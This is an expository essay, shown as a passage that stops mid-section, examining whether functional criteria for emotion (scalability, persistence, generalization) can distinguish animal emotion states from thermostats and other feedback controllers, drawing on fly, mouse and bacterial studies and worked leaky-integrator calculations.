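# Criteria for telling emotions apart from simple feedback control

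## Why functional definitions of emotion may include thermostats

A functional definition of emotion identifies an emotion by what it does, rather than by how it feels or what it consists of. Fear, for example, is whatever state arises in the face of danger and makes a creature freeze, flee or fight. Such definitions appeal to biologists because experimenters can check them from the outside, in flies as well as people, and to philosophers because they leave open whether an octopus or a robot is sometimes afraid. But simple machines also detect conditions and act on them. If an emotion only has to register that something matters and change behaviour accordingly, a room thermostat comes close to having one. Researchers have proposed further requirements that would exclude such cases, which raises the question of whether these requirements mark a real difference or were chosen just to exclude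 thermostats.

When a room with a thermostat set to 20 °C cools to 18 °C, a sensor registers the drop and the boiler runs until the room is back at 20 °C. This process can be described in emotional terms: the thermostat dislikes the cold, becomes agitated when the room cools, acts to warm it and then calms down. The description predicts the boiler's behaviour reasonably well, but almost everybody thinks it is false, most obviously because a thermostat feels nothing. A functional definition of emotion can't exclude the thermostat for that reason, because it doesn't mention feeling. There are other differences that could exclude it. The thermostat's "agitation" ends as soon as the room is warm, doesn't vary in intensity, and doesn't change how the thermostat responds to anything else, since it responds only to temperature. Each of these differences corresponds to a criterion that has been seriously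 proposed.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) discuss a recent claim that a language model has "functional emotions". They argue that the claim assumes the function of an emotion is to detect emotionally relevant situations and shape outputs accordingly. Such a definition may include thermostats, which also detect a situation and shape an output. Goldenberg and Gross grant that the definition captures something real, but object that it leaves out how an emotion reorganizes attention, speed of decision and motivation.

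### How feedback control works

A thermostat is a standard example of feedback control, in which a device measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers call the target the set point and the difference the error. For a heater, the error at time *t*, written *e(t)*, is the set point minus the measured temperature. The simplest scheme is on-off control, which runs the heater at full power while the error is above zero and shuts it off otherwise.

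Proportional control makes the response graded. The output *u(t)*, here the heating power, is the present error multiplied by a constant that the engineer chooses:

*u(t)* = *K*ₚ × *e(t)*

A purely proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, which is how far the room is below its target temperature. If the target is 20 °C, the controller supplies no heat when the room is at exactly 20 °C. But a house leaks warmth through its walls, so it needs some heating even then. The room therefore settles slightly below the target, where the remaining error produces just enough heat to balance the leak.

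Integral control cures this by responding to the error summed over time:

*u(t)* = *K*ᵢ × ∫₀ᵗ *e(s)* d*s*

When the room reaches 20 °C, the controller's sum of past temperature errors stops growing but does not return to zero, so the heating continues. The sum shrinks only if the room overshoots and the error turns negative. An output that continues after its trigger has gone is very close to what emotion researchers call persistence, so the type of controller matters as well as the presence of feedback control.

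Some theorists think the resemblance between emotion and feedback control reveals what emotions are. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) identifies particular emotions with particular events in a loop. Surprise is news that an outcome deviates from its target. Grief is the deletion of the loop after the mind has failed to find any action that reaches even a lower target, and ecstasy is the creation of a new loop. A thermostat registers deviations, but it cannot abandon its 20 °C target or adopt another goal, so on this theory it could have little more than surprise. Petersen's *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion* instead describes emotions as the feedback mechanism of a creature whose function is to learn. They supply the error signal that adjusts the connections in the creature's network, whereas a thermostat's error signal controls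 the boiler without changing the thermostat itself.

These accounts exclude the thermostat by requiring mechanisms beyond the feedback loop, but it is unclear how many of these emotion needs. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) treats emotions as control processes that bias what a system retrieves, how it evaluates and which action it selects, and explores whether simple shortcuts could do this without complex integrating mechanisms. If they could, the thermostat's simplicity alone would not be a reason to exclude it.

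### Emotion states and feelings

In everyday English, "emotion" covers both a state that drives behaviour and the experience of being in it. Scientists who study animals usually separate the two. They define an emotion state as an internal state that significant events trigger and that changes behaviour, body and cognition, whether or not anyone feels it. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a similar distinction, which *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* adopts. On this view, emotions are reactions that regulate the body and prepare it to act, while feelings are mental representations of the bodily changes involved.

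Paul and Mendl (2018) point out in *Animal emotion* that the conscious component is generally the central feature of an emotion in ordinary usage, so a definition that omits it departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Researchers also disagree about what the word means. The survey *Animal emotions and consciousness* asked 100 animal researchers to define emotion, and 81 did. The surveyors sorted the definitions by four recurring components, one of which was subjective experience. Only about half of the definitions contained more than one component.

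The main argument for setting feeling aside is practical. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, note that verbal report is at present the only way to assess feelings. If emotions were feelings, we could study them only in humans. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, add that feelings don't distinguish emotions from similar states. Pain and hunger, like emotions, feel good or bad and push a creature to act, so it is hard to say from the feeling alone why fear is an emotion and hunger is not. Adolphs and Andler "bracket" feeling, meaning that they leave it for later without denying that animals have it.

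Defining emotions by their causes and effects, without requiring conscious feeling, seems sensible for laboratory research. However, researchers using such a definition can't exclude a thermostat simply because it lacks feelings. Any reason for excluding it must come from the causes and effects of its states.

### Defining a state by its causes and effects

Philosophers call this kind of definition functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with pain. If the activity of certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain in humans, then humans are in pain when those fibres are active, but a Martian with silicon parts is also in pain if something inside it plays the same role. Loaiza (2022), in *Non-Human Animal Emotions*, sketches fear in the same way. The input is the perception of a dangerous event, and the output is fleeing or fighting. Between the two, the system evaluates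 the event, considers strategies and chooses one. On this account, any system capable of these steps can be afraid, whatever it is made of.

The philosopher Ned Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, showed how to write such a definition exactly, and how easily it misfires. Take a toy theory of pain: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Now replace the mental words with variables. The result is:

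*x* is in pain if and only if there are two states, *F* and *G*, such that skin damage causes *F*, *F* causes both "ouch" and *G*, *G* causes brow wrinkling, and *x* is in *F*.

The right-hand side of the definition contains no mental words, as intended. But as Block observes, it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way, and that machine would satisfy the definition without having any pain.

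A bare functional definition of emotion can also include thermostats. On this definition, *x* is in an emotion state if and only if there is a state *F* such that a condition that matters to *x* causes *F*, *F* causes behaviour suited to that condition, and *x* is in *F*. In a thermostat, *F* is a closed switch. One could object that a cold room matters to the people in it but not to the thermostat. The definition then needs an account of mattering that uses no mental words. If a condition matters when the system acts to end it, the thermostat qualifies. If a condition matters when it threatens the system's survival, an ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, since 18 °C does it no harm, but a thermostat that protects its own circuits from frost does.

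Requiring a state to have a history does little to exclude thermostats either. Adolphs and Andler hold that knowing what a state is for requires knowing where it came from. On their view, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that came into existence this minute would have no emotions until it had built up some history of dealing with the world. But they accept engineering as a history, alongside evolution and learning, and a thermostat has an engineering history that gives its closed switch the function of warming the room.

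### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Block's terms for the two errors are still in use. A theory is too liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and too chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. Block argued that avoiding one error leads to the other. Suppose a functionalist places no restriction on what a system's inputs and outputs can be. Then someone rich enough could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits, debits and growth rates were related to one another as a person's mental states are, and Bolivia's economy would have a mind under the definition. If the functionalist instead describes the outputs as movements of arms and legs, the definition excludes any intelligent creature built like a snake. If the outputs are nerve impulses, it excludes every machine. Block doubted that any description was both specific enough to avoid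 the first error and general enough to avoid the second, though he offered this as a challenge to functionalists, not a conclusive refutation.

Stricter definitions of emotion can exclude thermostats, but they also make it harder to establish which animals have emotions. Paul and Mendl compare the 2014 framework with two stricter proposals. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit, where a reward is something an animal will learn an arbitrary new action to get. This excludes thermostats and single-celled organisms that swim up a chemical gradient towards food, because neither has learned its action. But it also leaves the status of many birds, reptiles, fish and invertebrates unknown, because clean tests of such learning are scarce. An account based on the work of the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine also requires the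 animal to act with a particular outcome in view. When Paul and Mendl wrote, nobody had replicated the key experiments in any animal but the rat. The lack of tests doesn't show that other animals fail to meet the definition, but a definition that so far covers only one laboratory species with confidence has a serious drawback, even if it excludes thermostats.

Another way to narrow a functional definition is to add a requirement about ancestry. According to Loaiza, the philosopher Paul Griffiths and others object that functional definitions of emotion are too liberal, and hold that an animal has fear only if the mechanism behind its behaviour shares a common origin with ours. This test excludes thermostats, but it also excludes robots and Martians, and an octopus that squirts ink and flees would pass only if biologists could trace the right lineage. Loaiza replies that researchers have to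 recognize fear by its role before they can ask whether two species produce it by related mechanisms. This is a good reply, but it does not show how a functional definition could exclude thermostats.

A more promising response is to learn from the counterexample. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss John Searle's story of a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook. They agree that neither the man nor the whole arrangement understands Chinese, because the arrangement can respond to the word for "book" but not to a book. In their view, the intuition that nothing understands Chinese fades if the same rules are connected to a robot that sees and moves about. So the case shows which roles matter, and functionalism survives. A functionalist about emotion would likewise admit that the thermostat plays a role, argue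 that this role is too simple, and specify what a richer one contains.

### The lists of criteria

Anderson and Adolphs made the best-known attempt to do that. They wanted to look for emotion in fruit flies and worms, which have neither human faces nor an amygdala, the brain structure that mammals need for much of their fear behaviour. They proposed four properties, which they call "emotion primitives":

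- Scalability: the state comes in degrees, and its strength changes how much or in what way the animal responds. Prey may freeze while a predator is some way off and run when it comes close.
- Valence: the state has a positive or negative direction, which shows most simply in approach or withdrawal.
- Persistence: the state outlasts the stimulus that set it off. Stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat.
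- Generalization across contexts: a state that arises in one situation alters responses to different stimuli in another.

They connect generalization with two other properties. Many different stimuli can produce the same state, and that state simultaneously affects hormones, heart rate, attention and memory, as well as movement.

Later lists add to the features above. In a comment on Adolphs and Andler's paper, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino summarizes their list as also including an appraisal of the stimulus, the involvement of the whole organism, a tendency to interrupt other activity while remaining open to regulation, and communication with others. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence on insects and other invertebrates using seven features. It keeps the original four and adds global coordination (the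 state engages the whole organism), automaticity (it changes behaviour quickly and involuntarily) and social communication (its signals inform or influence others).

"Generalization" can refer to different requirements. Baciadonna and colleagues describe it as the transfer of responses to *similar* stimuli. A dog that has learned to salivate at one tone and also salivates at a neighbouring tone meets that condition. That is not enough for the 2014 condition, which requires an effect on responses to something quite different, in a different setting. "Generalization across contexts" refers to the 2014 condition, which is much harder to satisfy.

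All these lists contrast emotions with reflexes. Anderson and Adolphs use persistence, generalization and multiple effects to distinguish emotional behaviour from simple stimulus-response reflexes, and Baciadonna and colleagues recommend their seven features for the same purpose. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes emotions as a level of control between reflexes, which are too narrow and rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. He concedes that reflexes already have valence, but thinks the separation begins with features such as generalization and scalability. For example, only a tap below the kneecap triggers the knee jerk, only the leg moves, and by his account the response is all or none.

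Unlike a reflex, though, a controller changes its own next input, works towards a set point, and may store a running total of past errors. A proportional controller's output varies with the size of the error, so scalability, which is supposed to distinguish fear from the knee-jerk reflex, may not distinguish fear from a proportional thermostat. Adolphs's reason for excluding hunger and thirst does not exclude the thermostat either. He argues that those states are not emotions because they are not about a stimulus in the environment, but the thermostat's state, if it is about anything, is about the air in the room.

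Anderson and Adolphs consider the suggestion that insects are little "robots", bundles of reflexes connected by feedback loops. They answer that robots without central emotion states lack emotions by definition, and that insects with such states are not robots. This is true, but it leaves open which controllers, if any, have such a state. They also allow that engineers may one day build an approximation to one.

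### Three ways to use a criterion

How serious a problem thermostats pose for a criterion depends on how the criterion is used. It can serve as a necessary condition, so that anything without the feature has no emotion. Paul and Mendl read the 2014 list in a strong form of this kind, as a definition under which a species that shows all four primitives has a capacity for emotion. On this reading, a single missing feature is enough to exclude a thermostat or an animal, and a device that shows all four must be counted as having a capacity for emotion.

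Anderson and Adolphs themselves write more cautiously. They suggest looking, as a starting point, for behaviour with "some or all" of the properties, and then interfering with the brain to find out whether an internal state really causes it. Here the features serve as evidence, and the strength of evidence depends on the alternatives. In the usual form of Bayes' rule,

odds of an emotion state after seeing the feature = odds before × P(feature | emotion state) / P(feature | no emotion state)

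Suppose an insect keeps running long after a shadow has passed. If the only alternative to emotion is a reflex that stops when its stimulus does, this persistence would be very unlikely without emotion, so it is strong evidence for emotion. It is weaker evidence if the alternatives include controllers that keep a running total, because they can also keep responding after the stimulus ends. A thermostat's wiring diagram is available, so there is no hidden state to infer from its behavior. The only remaining question is whether its known mechanism should be called an emotion.

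Adolphs and Andler propose that an instance of emotion should show most of the listed features but need not show all of them, and that science may add or drop features as evidence comes in. This suits biology, where categories tend to have unclear boundaries, and it means that an animal or a machine can fail one test and still qualify. Adolphs and Andler don't specify how many features count as "most" or weight the features. A device with only scalability, valence and persistence would therefore have three of the four features from 2014 but only three of the seven from 2026.

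## Persistence and graded intensity

Persistence and scalability are the two features on these lists that an engineer could most easily build into a heater. A persistent state outlasts its trigger, and a scalable state varies in intensity. Greater intensity can strengthen a response, as when a more frightened animal runs faster, or change the kind of response. Anderson and Adolphs give the example of an octopus, which camouflages itself while a threat is distant but squirts ink and jets away when the threat comes close. They add that many theories of human emotion place mild concern, anxiety, fear and panic on a single scale of increasing intensity.

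Whether a machine shows persistence depends on what counts as its stimulus. Suppose somebody opens a window in January and shuts it ten minutes later. Even the simplest thermostat keeps the heating on long after the window is shut, because the room is still cold. If the open window is the stimulus, every thermostat shows persistence. But the thermostat responds only to the present temperature, and the effect lasts because the air in the room stays cold. Anderson and Adolphs are looking for a lasting state inside the animal, so the comparable test for a thermostat is whether any state inside it lasts after the room has returned to the set temperature.

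### Which controllers have these features

The simplest on-off control has neither persistence nor graded intensity, because the heater has only one strength and turns off as soon as the error is gone. A heater that switched at exactly 20 °C would turn on and off all evening, so most household thermostats switch it on at, say, 19 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which of those temperatures the room reached last. This gives the system some persistence, but the heater still has only one strength.

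Proportional control has gradation without persistence. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 5 °C. Holding the house at 20 °C then takes 1,500 watts. If a proportional controller with a 20 °C target supplies 500 watts per degree of error, the house settles at 17.5 °C, where the 2.5-degree error produces 1,250 watts, matching the heat loss.

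An integral term can supply another 500 watts for every degree-hour of accumulated error (one degree-hour is an error of one degree that lasts an hour). The accumulated error keeps growing as long as the house is too cold, so the house warms past 17.5 °C. By the time the house has settled at 20 °C, the accumulated error is three degree-hours. The current error is zero, so the proportional term supplies nothing, but the integral term keeps the heater running at 500 × 3 = 1,500 watts.

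The heater's persistence can be explained by the heat the room is still losing to the cold outside, but the same controller can also keep heating more than the room needs. If somebody leaves a window open for two hours, and the room stays three degrees too cold with the heater at its maximum, the controller's running sum of temperature error grows by six degree-hours. In four hours it grows by twelve. After the window closes and the room gets back to 20 °C, the heater stays at high power, because only a period of overheating can bring the sum down. The room becomes too hot, and it stays too hot for longer if the window was open for longer. Engineers call this integral windup and usually design it out.

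A feedback controller that changes the kind of response it makes is no harder to build than one that changes only the strength. Many heat-pump thermostats run the pump alone when a room is slightly cold, and add an electric back-up heater when the temperature falls more than a couple of degrees below the setting. The octopus similarly starts with a mild response and moves to a more demanding one.

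### Flies under a passing shadow

The best-known attempt to demonstrate both features in an insect came from Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. Gibson and colleagues (*Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, 2015) asked whether a fruit fly's response to an overhead shadow, like a predator's, is a bare reflex or expresses an internal state.

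In a Caltech study, researchers put flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly swept a dark paddle over it while software tracked the flies' movements. The shadows made flies run faster and hop, and occasionally freeze. In a film released with the study, a fly walks and grooms, jumps as the shadow passes, freezes for about five seconds and then escapes. The responses grew as the shadows accumulated and continued after the shadows stopped. Flies kept hopping or running for another 10 to 20 seconds, according to a short review by Stephen Thornquist for a Harvard science site.

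In another version of the experiment, the shadows appeared after hungry flies had gathered on a patch of food. The flies left the food, ran around the arena and returned only after a delay. Thornquist puts the delay at nearly a minute, while Caltech's release puts it at several seconds. The more shadows the researchers used, the longer the flies took to come back.

This delay is more informative than the running. Once the paddle had passed, the arena had the same food as before and no threat, and the flies were still hungry. A reflex that ended with its stimulus would have let them return as soon as they could walk back. Something inside the flies must have changed, and the change must have worn off gradually.

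Thornquist notes that only a small fraction of the flies hopped, and that a stronger stimulus increased the intensity of movement by relatively little. But Thornquist thinks a reflex clearly can't explain the persistence, which seems right. Anderson described the response as "richer and more complicated than a robotic-like avoidance reflex", though Gibson told Caltech that the work cannot settle whether flies have feelings.

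In Gibson and colleagues' model, however, a robot would need little more than reflexes to behave as the flies do. The model assumes an internal state that acts as a leaky integrator of exposure to the shadows. Each shadow adds to the state, which drains away between shadows.

### The leaky integrator worked through

A leaky integrator obeys the equation

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/τ + input

where *x* is the level of the state and τ, the time constant, sets how slowly it drains. With no input, *x* falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time τ. The following numbers are for illustration and do not come from the fly experiment. Let τ be 60 seconds, let each shadow add 1 to *x* at once, and let a fly count as calm, and go back to its food, when *x* drops below 0.5.

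After one shadow, *x* starts at 1 and decays as e^(−*t*/60). It reaches 0.5 after 60 × ln 2 seconds, or about 42 seconds.

Now suppose four shadows pass, 10 seconds apart. During each gap the state shrinks by a factor of e^(−10/60), which is about 0.846. Just after the fourth shadow, the level is therefore the 1 that this shadow added, plus what remains of the three before it:

1 + 0.846 + 0.717 + 0.607 ≈ 3.17

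The time to calm, measured from the last shadow, is τ × ln(peak/threshold). Here that is 60 × ln(3.17/0.5), or about 111 seconds. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Shadows, 10 s apart | Level after the last one | Time until calm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 42 s |
| 4 | 3.17 | 111 s |
| 8 | 4.80 | 136 s |
| Unlimited | 6.51 | 154 s |

With this one variable, the model reproduces the whole pattern that Gibson and colleagues saw at the food patch, where flies stayed away after the shadows stopped and stayed away longer after more shadows. It also predicts that going from one shadow to four adds 69 seconds to the delay, that going from four to eight adds only 25, and that no number of shadows at this spacing can push the delay past 154 seconds. Unlike a device that merely counted shadows, the fly would be no more disturbed by eight shadows five minutes apart than by a single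 one, because the state decays almost completely in each gap.

The researchers' own model is a simple integrator, and an engineer could put its equation into a toy robot with a capacitor and a resistor. The fly experiment is therefore good evidence against a simple reflex but poor evidence against a simple integrator.

The fly's state and the charge on a capacitor can follow the same equation and still be different kinds of things, because the equation describes how the level of a state changes over time, not what the state is. Persistence and scalability are also claims about how that level changes, so neither criterion can separate two systems that obey the same equation.

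### Whether these are two criteria or one

Anderson and Adolphs recognized part of this problem in 2014. They point out that the intensity of a state, for example during an encounter with a predator, may reflect sensory input that the brain has accumulated over time. Many neural circuits accumulate input through self-sustaining activity, which may continue after the input stops. They therefore suggest that persistence could be "a natural consequence" of the mechanism that produces scalability.

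The fly experiment fits this suggestion closely, because it varied the number of shadows. Caltech's release explains scalability in the same way, with the example that ten gunshots frighten a person more than one. But scaling with repetition requires a little persistence, because ten shadows can have a bigger effect than one only if some effect of the earlier shadows remains when the later ones arrive. A proportional controller has graded output, but it would respond to the tenth shadow exactly as it did to the first.

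Other systems can still meet one criterion without the other. A proportional thermostat, whose heating varies with the present error, is graded but doesn't persist, while a household thermostat with two switching points persists but isn't graded. Anderson and Adolphs's remark rules out counting the two features as separate pieces of evidence when one integrator could be responsible for both. Suppose each feature is three times as likely in a creature with an emotion state as in one without. If the features were independent, finding both would multiply the odds of an emotion state by nine. If everything that shows one also shows the other, finding both only triples the odds, because the second adds no evidence.

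### An integrator in the mouse brain

To show that an integrator exists in an animal, researchers have to find it in the brain; a fitted equation isn't enough. Anderson's group has come closest, working in mice. Stimulating neurons in one part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain of every vertebrate, makes a male mouse attack, but very few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for the missing signal in the joint activity of the whole population.

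They used recordings from six male mice that had each met intruders while wearing a miniature microscope. They fitted a model that compresses the activity of many neurons into seven or eight variables and estimates a time constant for each. This is the τ of the fly example, and it describes how quickly the variable returns to zero once its input stops. One variable stood out, with a time constant of more than 50 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average level was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed a male intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. No other variable distinguished aggressive behaviour from sniffing better than chance.

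The slow variable also outlasted the mouse's behavior. An attack bout lasted about five seconds on average, but the brain stayed in the corresponding state for about 80 seconds. After the researchers removed the intruder, the activity declined over tens of seconds.

Nair and colleagues call this pattern an approximate line attractor. The state of the population is like a marble in a long gully. If something knocks the marble up the side, it rolls back down, but it can rest anywhere along the floor, and its position there corresponds to the intensity of the aggression. In a perfect line attractor the floor would be level and the marble would stay where it was, but in the mouse the floor slopes slightly and the marble creeps towards the end that represents calm. The researchers therefore call the mechanism leaky. In some trials they removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds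 later. The newcomer's arrival pushed the activity away from the attractor, but it soon returned almost to where it had been.

Among 14 mice, those in which the variable decayed more slowly spent more of their time attacking. The decay's time constant statistically accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in attack time. This fits the view that persistence matters to emotion, but it is a correlation, and the slow activity might have come from another brain region or from a lingering smell.

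Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Activating chosen single neurons with light requires fixing the mouse's head in place, which prevents it from fighting, but the same neurons respond when a mouse watches other mice fight. In each of eight mice, the team identified five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow variable, removed the fighting mice, and then activated those neurons in two-second bursts, 20 seconds apart. Each burst raised the activity of the slow network, which fell only part of the way back before the next burst, so the effects added up. When the team instead activated neurons that belonged to a faster variable, the activity jumped and died away each time.

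So the adding up happens within this part of the hypothalamus and does not depend on continuing sights and smells. The build-up levelled off after the third burst. A standard leaky integrator with a time constant of 100 seconds would have kept rising noticeably for several more, so the biological version seems to have an upper limit.

The paper's title calls this an affective state, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Activating the neurons caused no overt change in the mice's behaviour, though the mice were in no position to attack anything. Earlier work had shown that increasingly strong stimulation of the wider population takes a freely moving mouse from sniffing to mounting to attack. Even so, Vinograd and colleagues established what causes the lingering activity, but not how much of the mouse's lingering aggression that activity causes.

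Similar slow variables accompany other behaviour. Nair and colleagues found one in the same region during mating, involving largely different neurons. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports one in female mice. But Nair and colleagues found none in a neighbouring region that also controls mating. There, different neurons became active in turn as the mouse sniffed, mounted and mated, and the activity tracked each action closely. So even in an animal that has the persistent state, much of the neural activity behind the same behaviour doesn't persist.

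### Bacteria, worms, kettles and a game

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses integral control even though it has no neurons. It swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles, and it finds food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving. When molecules of an attractive nutrient bind to its receptors, the receptors become less active and the cell tumbles less often. Enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags make the receptors more active again, until tumbling returns to its usual rate even though the nutrient is still there. Because the tags accumulate while receptor activity is below its usual level, their number amounts to a running sum of past errors.

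The tags stay on after the error has reached zero, like the degree-hours in the thermostat. If the nutrient then disappears, the receptors have too many tags, and the cell tumbles more than usual until its enzymes have removed the surplus. The cell generally takes longer to adjust to bigger changes in concentration. The bacterium thus has an internal state that is graded, outlasts the stimulus and influences what the cell does next. Anderson and Adolphs allow persistence to appear either in behaviour or in "associated state variables", and the tags seem to qualify.

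The bacterium also shows that a lasting internal state and lasting behaviour are different things. While the nutrient is present and steady, the stored sum persists and returns the behaviour to normal. An observer who watched only the swimming would see the response end before its stimulus did, which is the opposite of persistence, and would not detect the lasting state that caused this.

Lasting states are easy to see in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. On a patch of food, a worm alternates between roaming, when it travels quickly, and dwelling, when it stays roughly in place. Each state can last for minutes. Anderson and Adolphs cite experiments that traced these states to opposing chemical signals in the worm's nervous system and produced persistent roaming by activating a particular set of neurons with light. They count this as an example of the kind of persistence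 they mean. But roaming and dwelling look more like two separate states than points on a scale, and worms change from one to the other without an obvious trigger. The worm's states clearly persist, but an emotion state also has to be a response to something significant, and it is much less clear that roaming and dwelling are.

A cooling kettle meets both criteria more neatly than the worm does. The gap between its temperature and the room's shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap, so it follows the same equation as the model fly. If τ is 60 minutes, the gap halves in about 42 minutes, and a kettle that starts hotter takes longer to cool to any given temperature. Nobody thinks the kettle has an emotion. The natural explanation, and a good one, is that its heat doesn't make it *do* anything, but that is unrelated to how long the heat lasts or whether it comes in degrees.

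The simulation in Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, does connect a lingering state to behaviour. Berga's software runs a text-based game world whose characters have one of six emotions at a time, each with an intensity between 0 and 1. Fear inclines a character to flee, anger to fight and joy to socialize. When a new event occurs, the program computes an intensity for it and blends this with the intensity of whatever the character felt before:

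new intensity = 0.7 × intensity of the present event + 0.3 × previous intensity

Berga calls this emotional persistence. It is a leaky integrator that updates once per event, and less than 3 per cent of the original intensity remains after three further events. The blend ignores which emotion the previous intensity belonged to, so anger can, oddly, increase the joy that follows it. A character who achieves a goal gets a joy of 0.67 if the previous intensity was 0.5, but 0.71 after being angry at 0.60. One could defend this as general arousal carrying over from one emotion to another, but the formula would give the same result after sadness of equal intensity, and Berga classes sadness as a low-arousal state.

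A separate timer makes emotions last, because the blend has an effect only when another event occurs. In one test, a character achieved a goal and nothing else happened. Its joy stayed at exactly 0.67 for 40 simulation steps, each representing a minute of game time, then dropped by 0.15 every five steps and was gone within the hour. The timer runs longer for stronger emotions, up to a maximum of 60 steps, so duration increases with intensity, as it did in the flies. The characters therefore satisfy both criteria.

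Berga ran these tests on the emotion module alone, outside the game world. They confirm that the program carries out its formulas, which is reasonable for a programmer to check, but they are very weak evidence of emotion because the timer would produce the same result whether or not an emotion state was present. Berga chose how long the joy would last, whereas the longer delay in flies was a finding about how they behave.

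### Duration, mechanism and use

So many unlikely things persist that the criterion should perhaps require more than persistence alone, but a minimum duration would sort the cases badly. Kettles stay hot for an hour and houses stay warm overnight, while the fly's agitation lasts for seconds or minutes, the mouse's aggressive state fades within minutes, and the response to a puff of air in the eye, studied in mice and people, is briefer still. Any minimum that excluded the kettle would also exclude these responses. A longer duration also doesn't require a more complex system. Raising τ in the fly model from 60 seconds to 600 lengthens the delay after one shadow from 42 seconds to about seven minutes, and the delays after several shadows grow more than tenfold, but the model is still a single variable that fills and drains.

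A more sensible rule would require the state to last as long as its cause is likely to matter, but a light with a motion sensor can meet that rule too. A fly benefits from staying wary for a while after a predator's shadow passes, because the predator may well cast another soon, and evolution could have set the rate of decay accordingly. Similarly, the light's designer set it to stay on for several minutes after the last movement because somebody may still be in the room. A functionalist who accepts engineering as a source of function, as Adolphs and Andler do, can't dismiss the light just because it didn't evolve.

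Requiring that the system actively maintain the state seems more promising at first. A hot kettle just loses heat, while connections among neurons in the mouse's slow network sustain its activity. Vinograd and colleagues found that this activity decayed more slowly in mice with stronger functional connections in the network. Across eight mice, these connections statistically accounted for 87 per cent of the differences in decay time.

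But part of the mouse's mechanism does resemble the kettle, because the activity lasts partly due to chemicals that take time to clear. When Vinograd and colleagues simulated the network with only fast connections between neurons, its activity died away too soon. To match the mice, they had to assume slow chemical signals that each fade over about 20 seconds, and the connections then stretched the activity over a minute or more. Caltech reports a similar result for fear. When researchers modelled the lasting activity in a mouse's hypothalamus after it met or heard a rat, only a combination of feedback between neurons and slow release of chemicals could explain the data.

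Brains also use active maintenance for purposes unrelated to emotion. Vinograd and colleagues mention that theorists have proposed similar attractors for head direction and eye position. After a person glances to the left, a network in the brainstem holds the eyes there by keeping up a graded level of activity, even though the command to move them has ended. In the dark this activity decays and the eyes drift slowly back towards the centre. Holding one's gaze therefore involves a persistent, scalable, actively maintained state in a living brain, but it isn't an emotion. To exclude it by mechanism, one would have to specify which neurons or chemicals are the emotional ones. That would tie the criterion to particular species, which the list was meant to avoid.

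The remaining criterion is how a system uses the lingering state. This rules out the ordinary kettle, whose heat controls nothing. It doesn't rule out a kettle whose lid stays locked until the water is safe, a motion-sensor light, or a thermostat whose sum of past errors controls the boiler. In each of these devices, though, the state affects only one output, for the purpose the designer intended. In the thermostat, accumulated cold leads only to more heating. In the flies, a shadow changed whether hungry animals would eat, even though the food had no connection with the shadow.

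Anderson and Adolphs describe a state's influence on how an animal responds to unrelated things as one consequence of persistence. A state that ended with its stimulus couldn't affect how the animal responded to something else a minute later. But the thermostat's sum also lasts and has no such effect, so persistence is necessary for this influence but not sufficient. If lingering states count only when they change how a creature responds to unrelated things, then generalization across contexts is the requirement that excludes the thermostat. Researchers have tested for it in shaken bees and stressed crayfish.

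## Carrying over from one context to another

In generalization across contexts, a state that arises in one situation alters responses to unrelated stimuli in another. For example, a driver who has just avoided a collision may snap at a shopkeeper ten minutes later because the near miss produced a state that still affects the driver's behavior.

To test for carryover in animals, researchers expose one group to a significant event and leave another group alone. They then give both groups a task with no obvious connection to the event. If the groups behave differently, something has carried over. The main difficulty is working out what it was.

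### Two other things called generalization

Baciadonna and colleagues define generalization as the transfer of a learned response to similar stimuli. This requires only a loose match between the new stimulus and the old one, not a lasting state. They also credit fruit flies with "generalization across contexts" because shadows drove the flies off their food, but that example doesn't fit their definition, since food doesn't resemble a shadow.

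"Generalization" can also mean that many triggers produce one state. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* (2022) summarizes Anderson and Adolphs's property as the same emotion occurring in different contexts or in response to different triggers. Adolphs now calls generalization a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture. A tiger, a bear and a person with a gun can all cause fear (fan-in), and fear can make someone hide, run or fight (fan-out).

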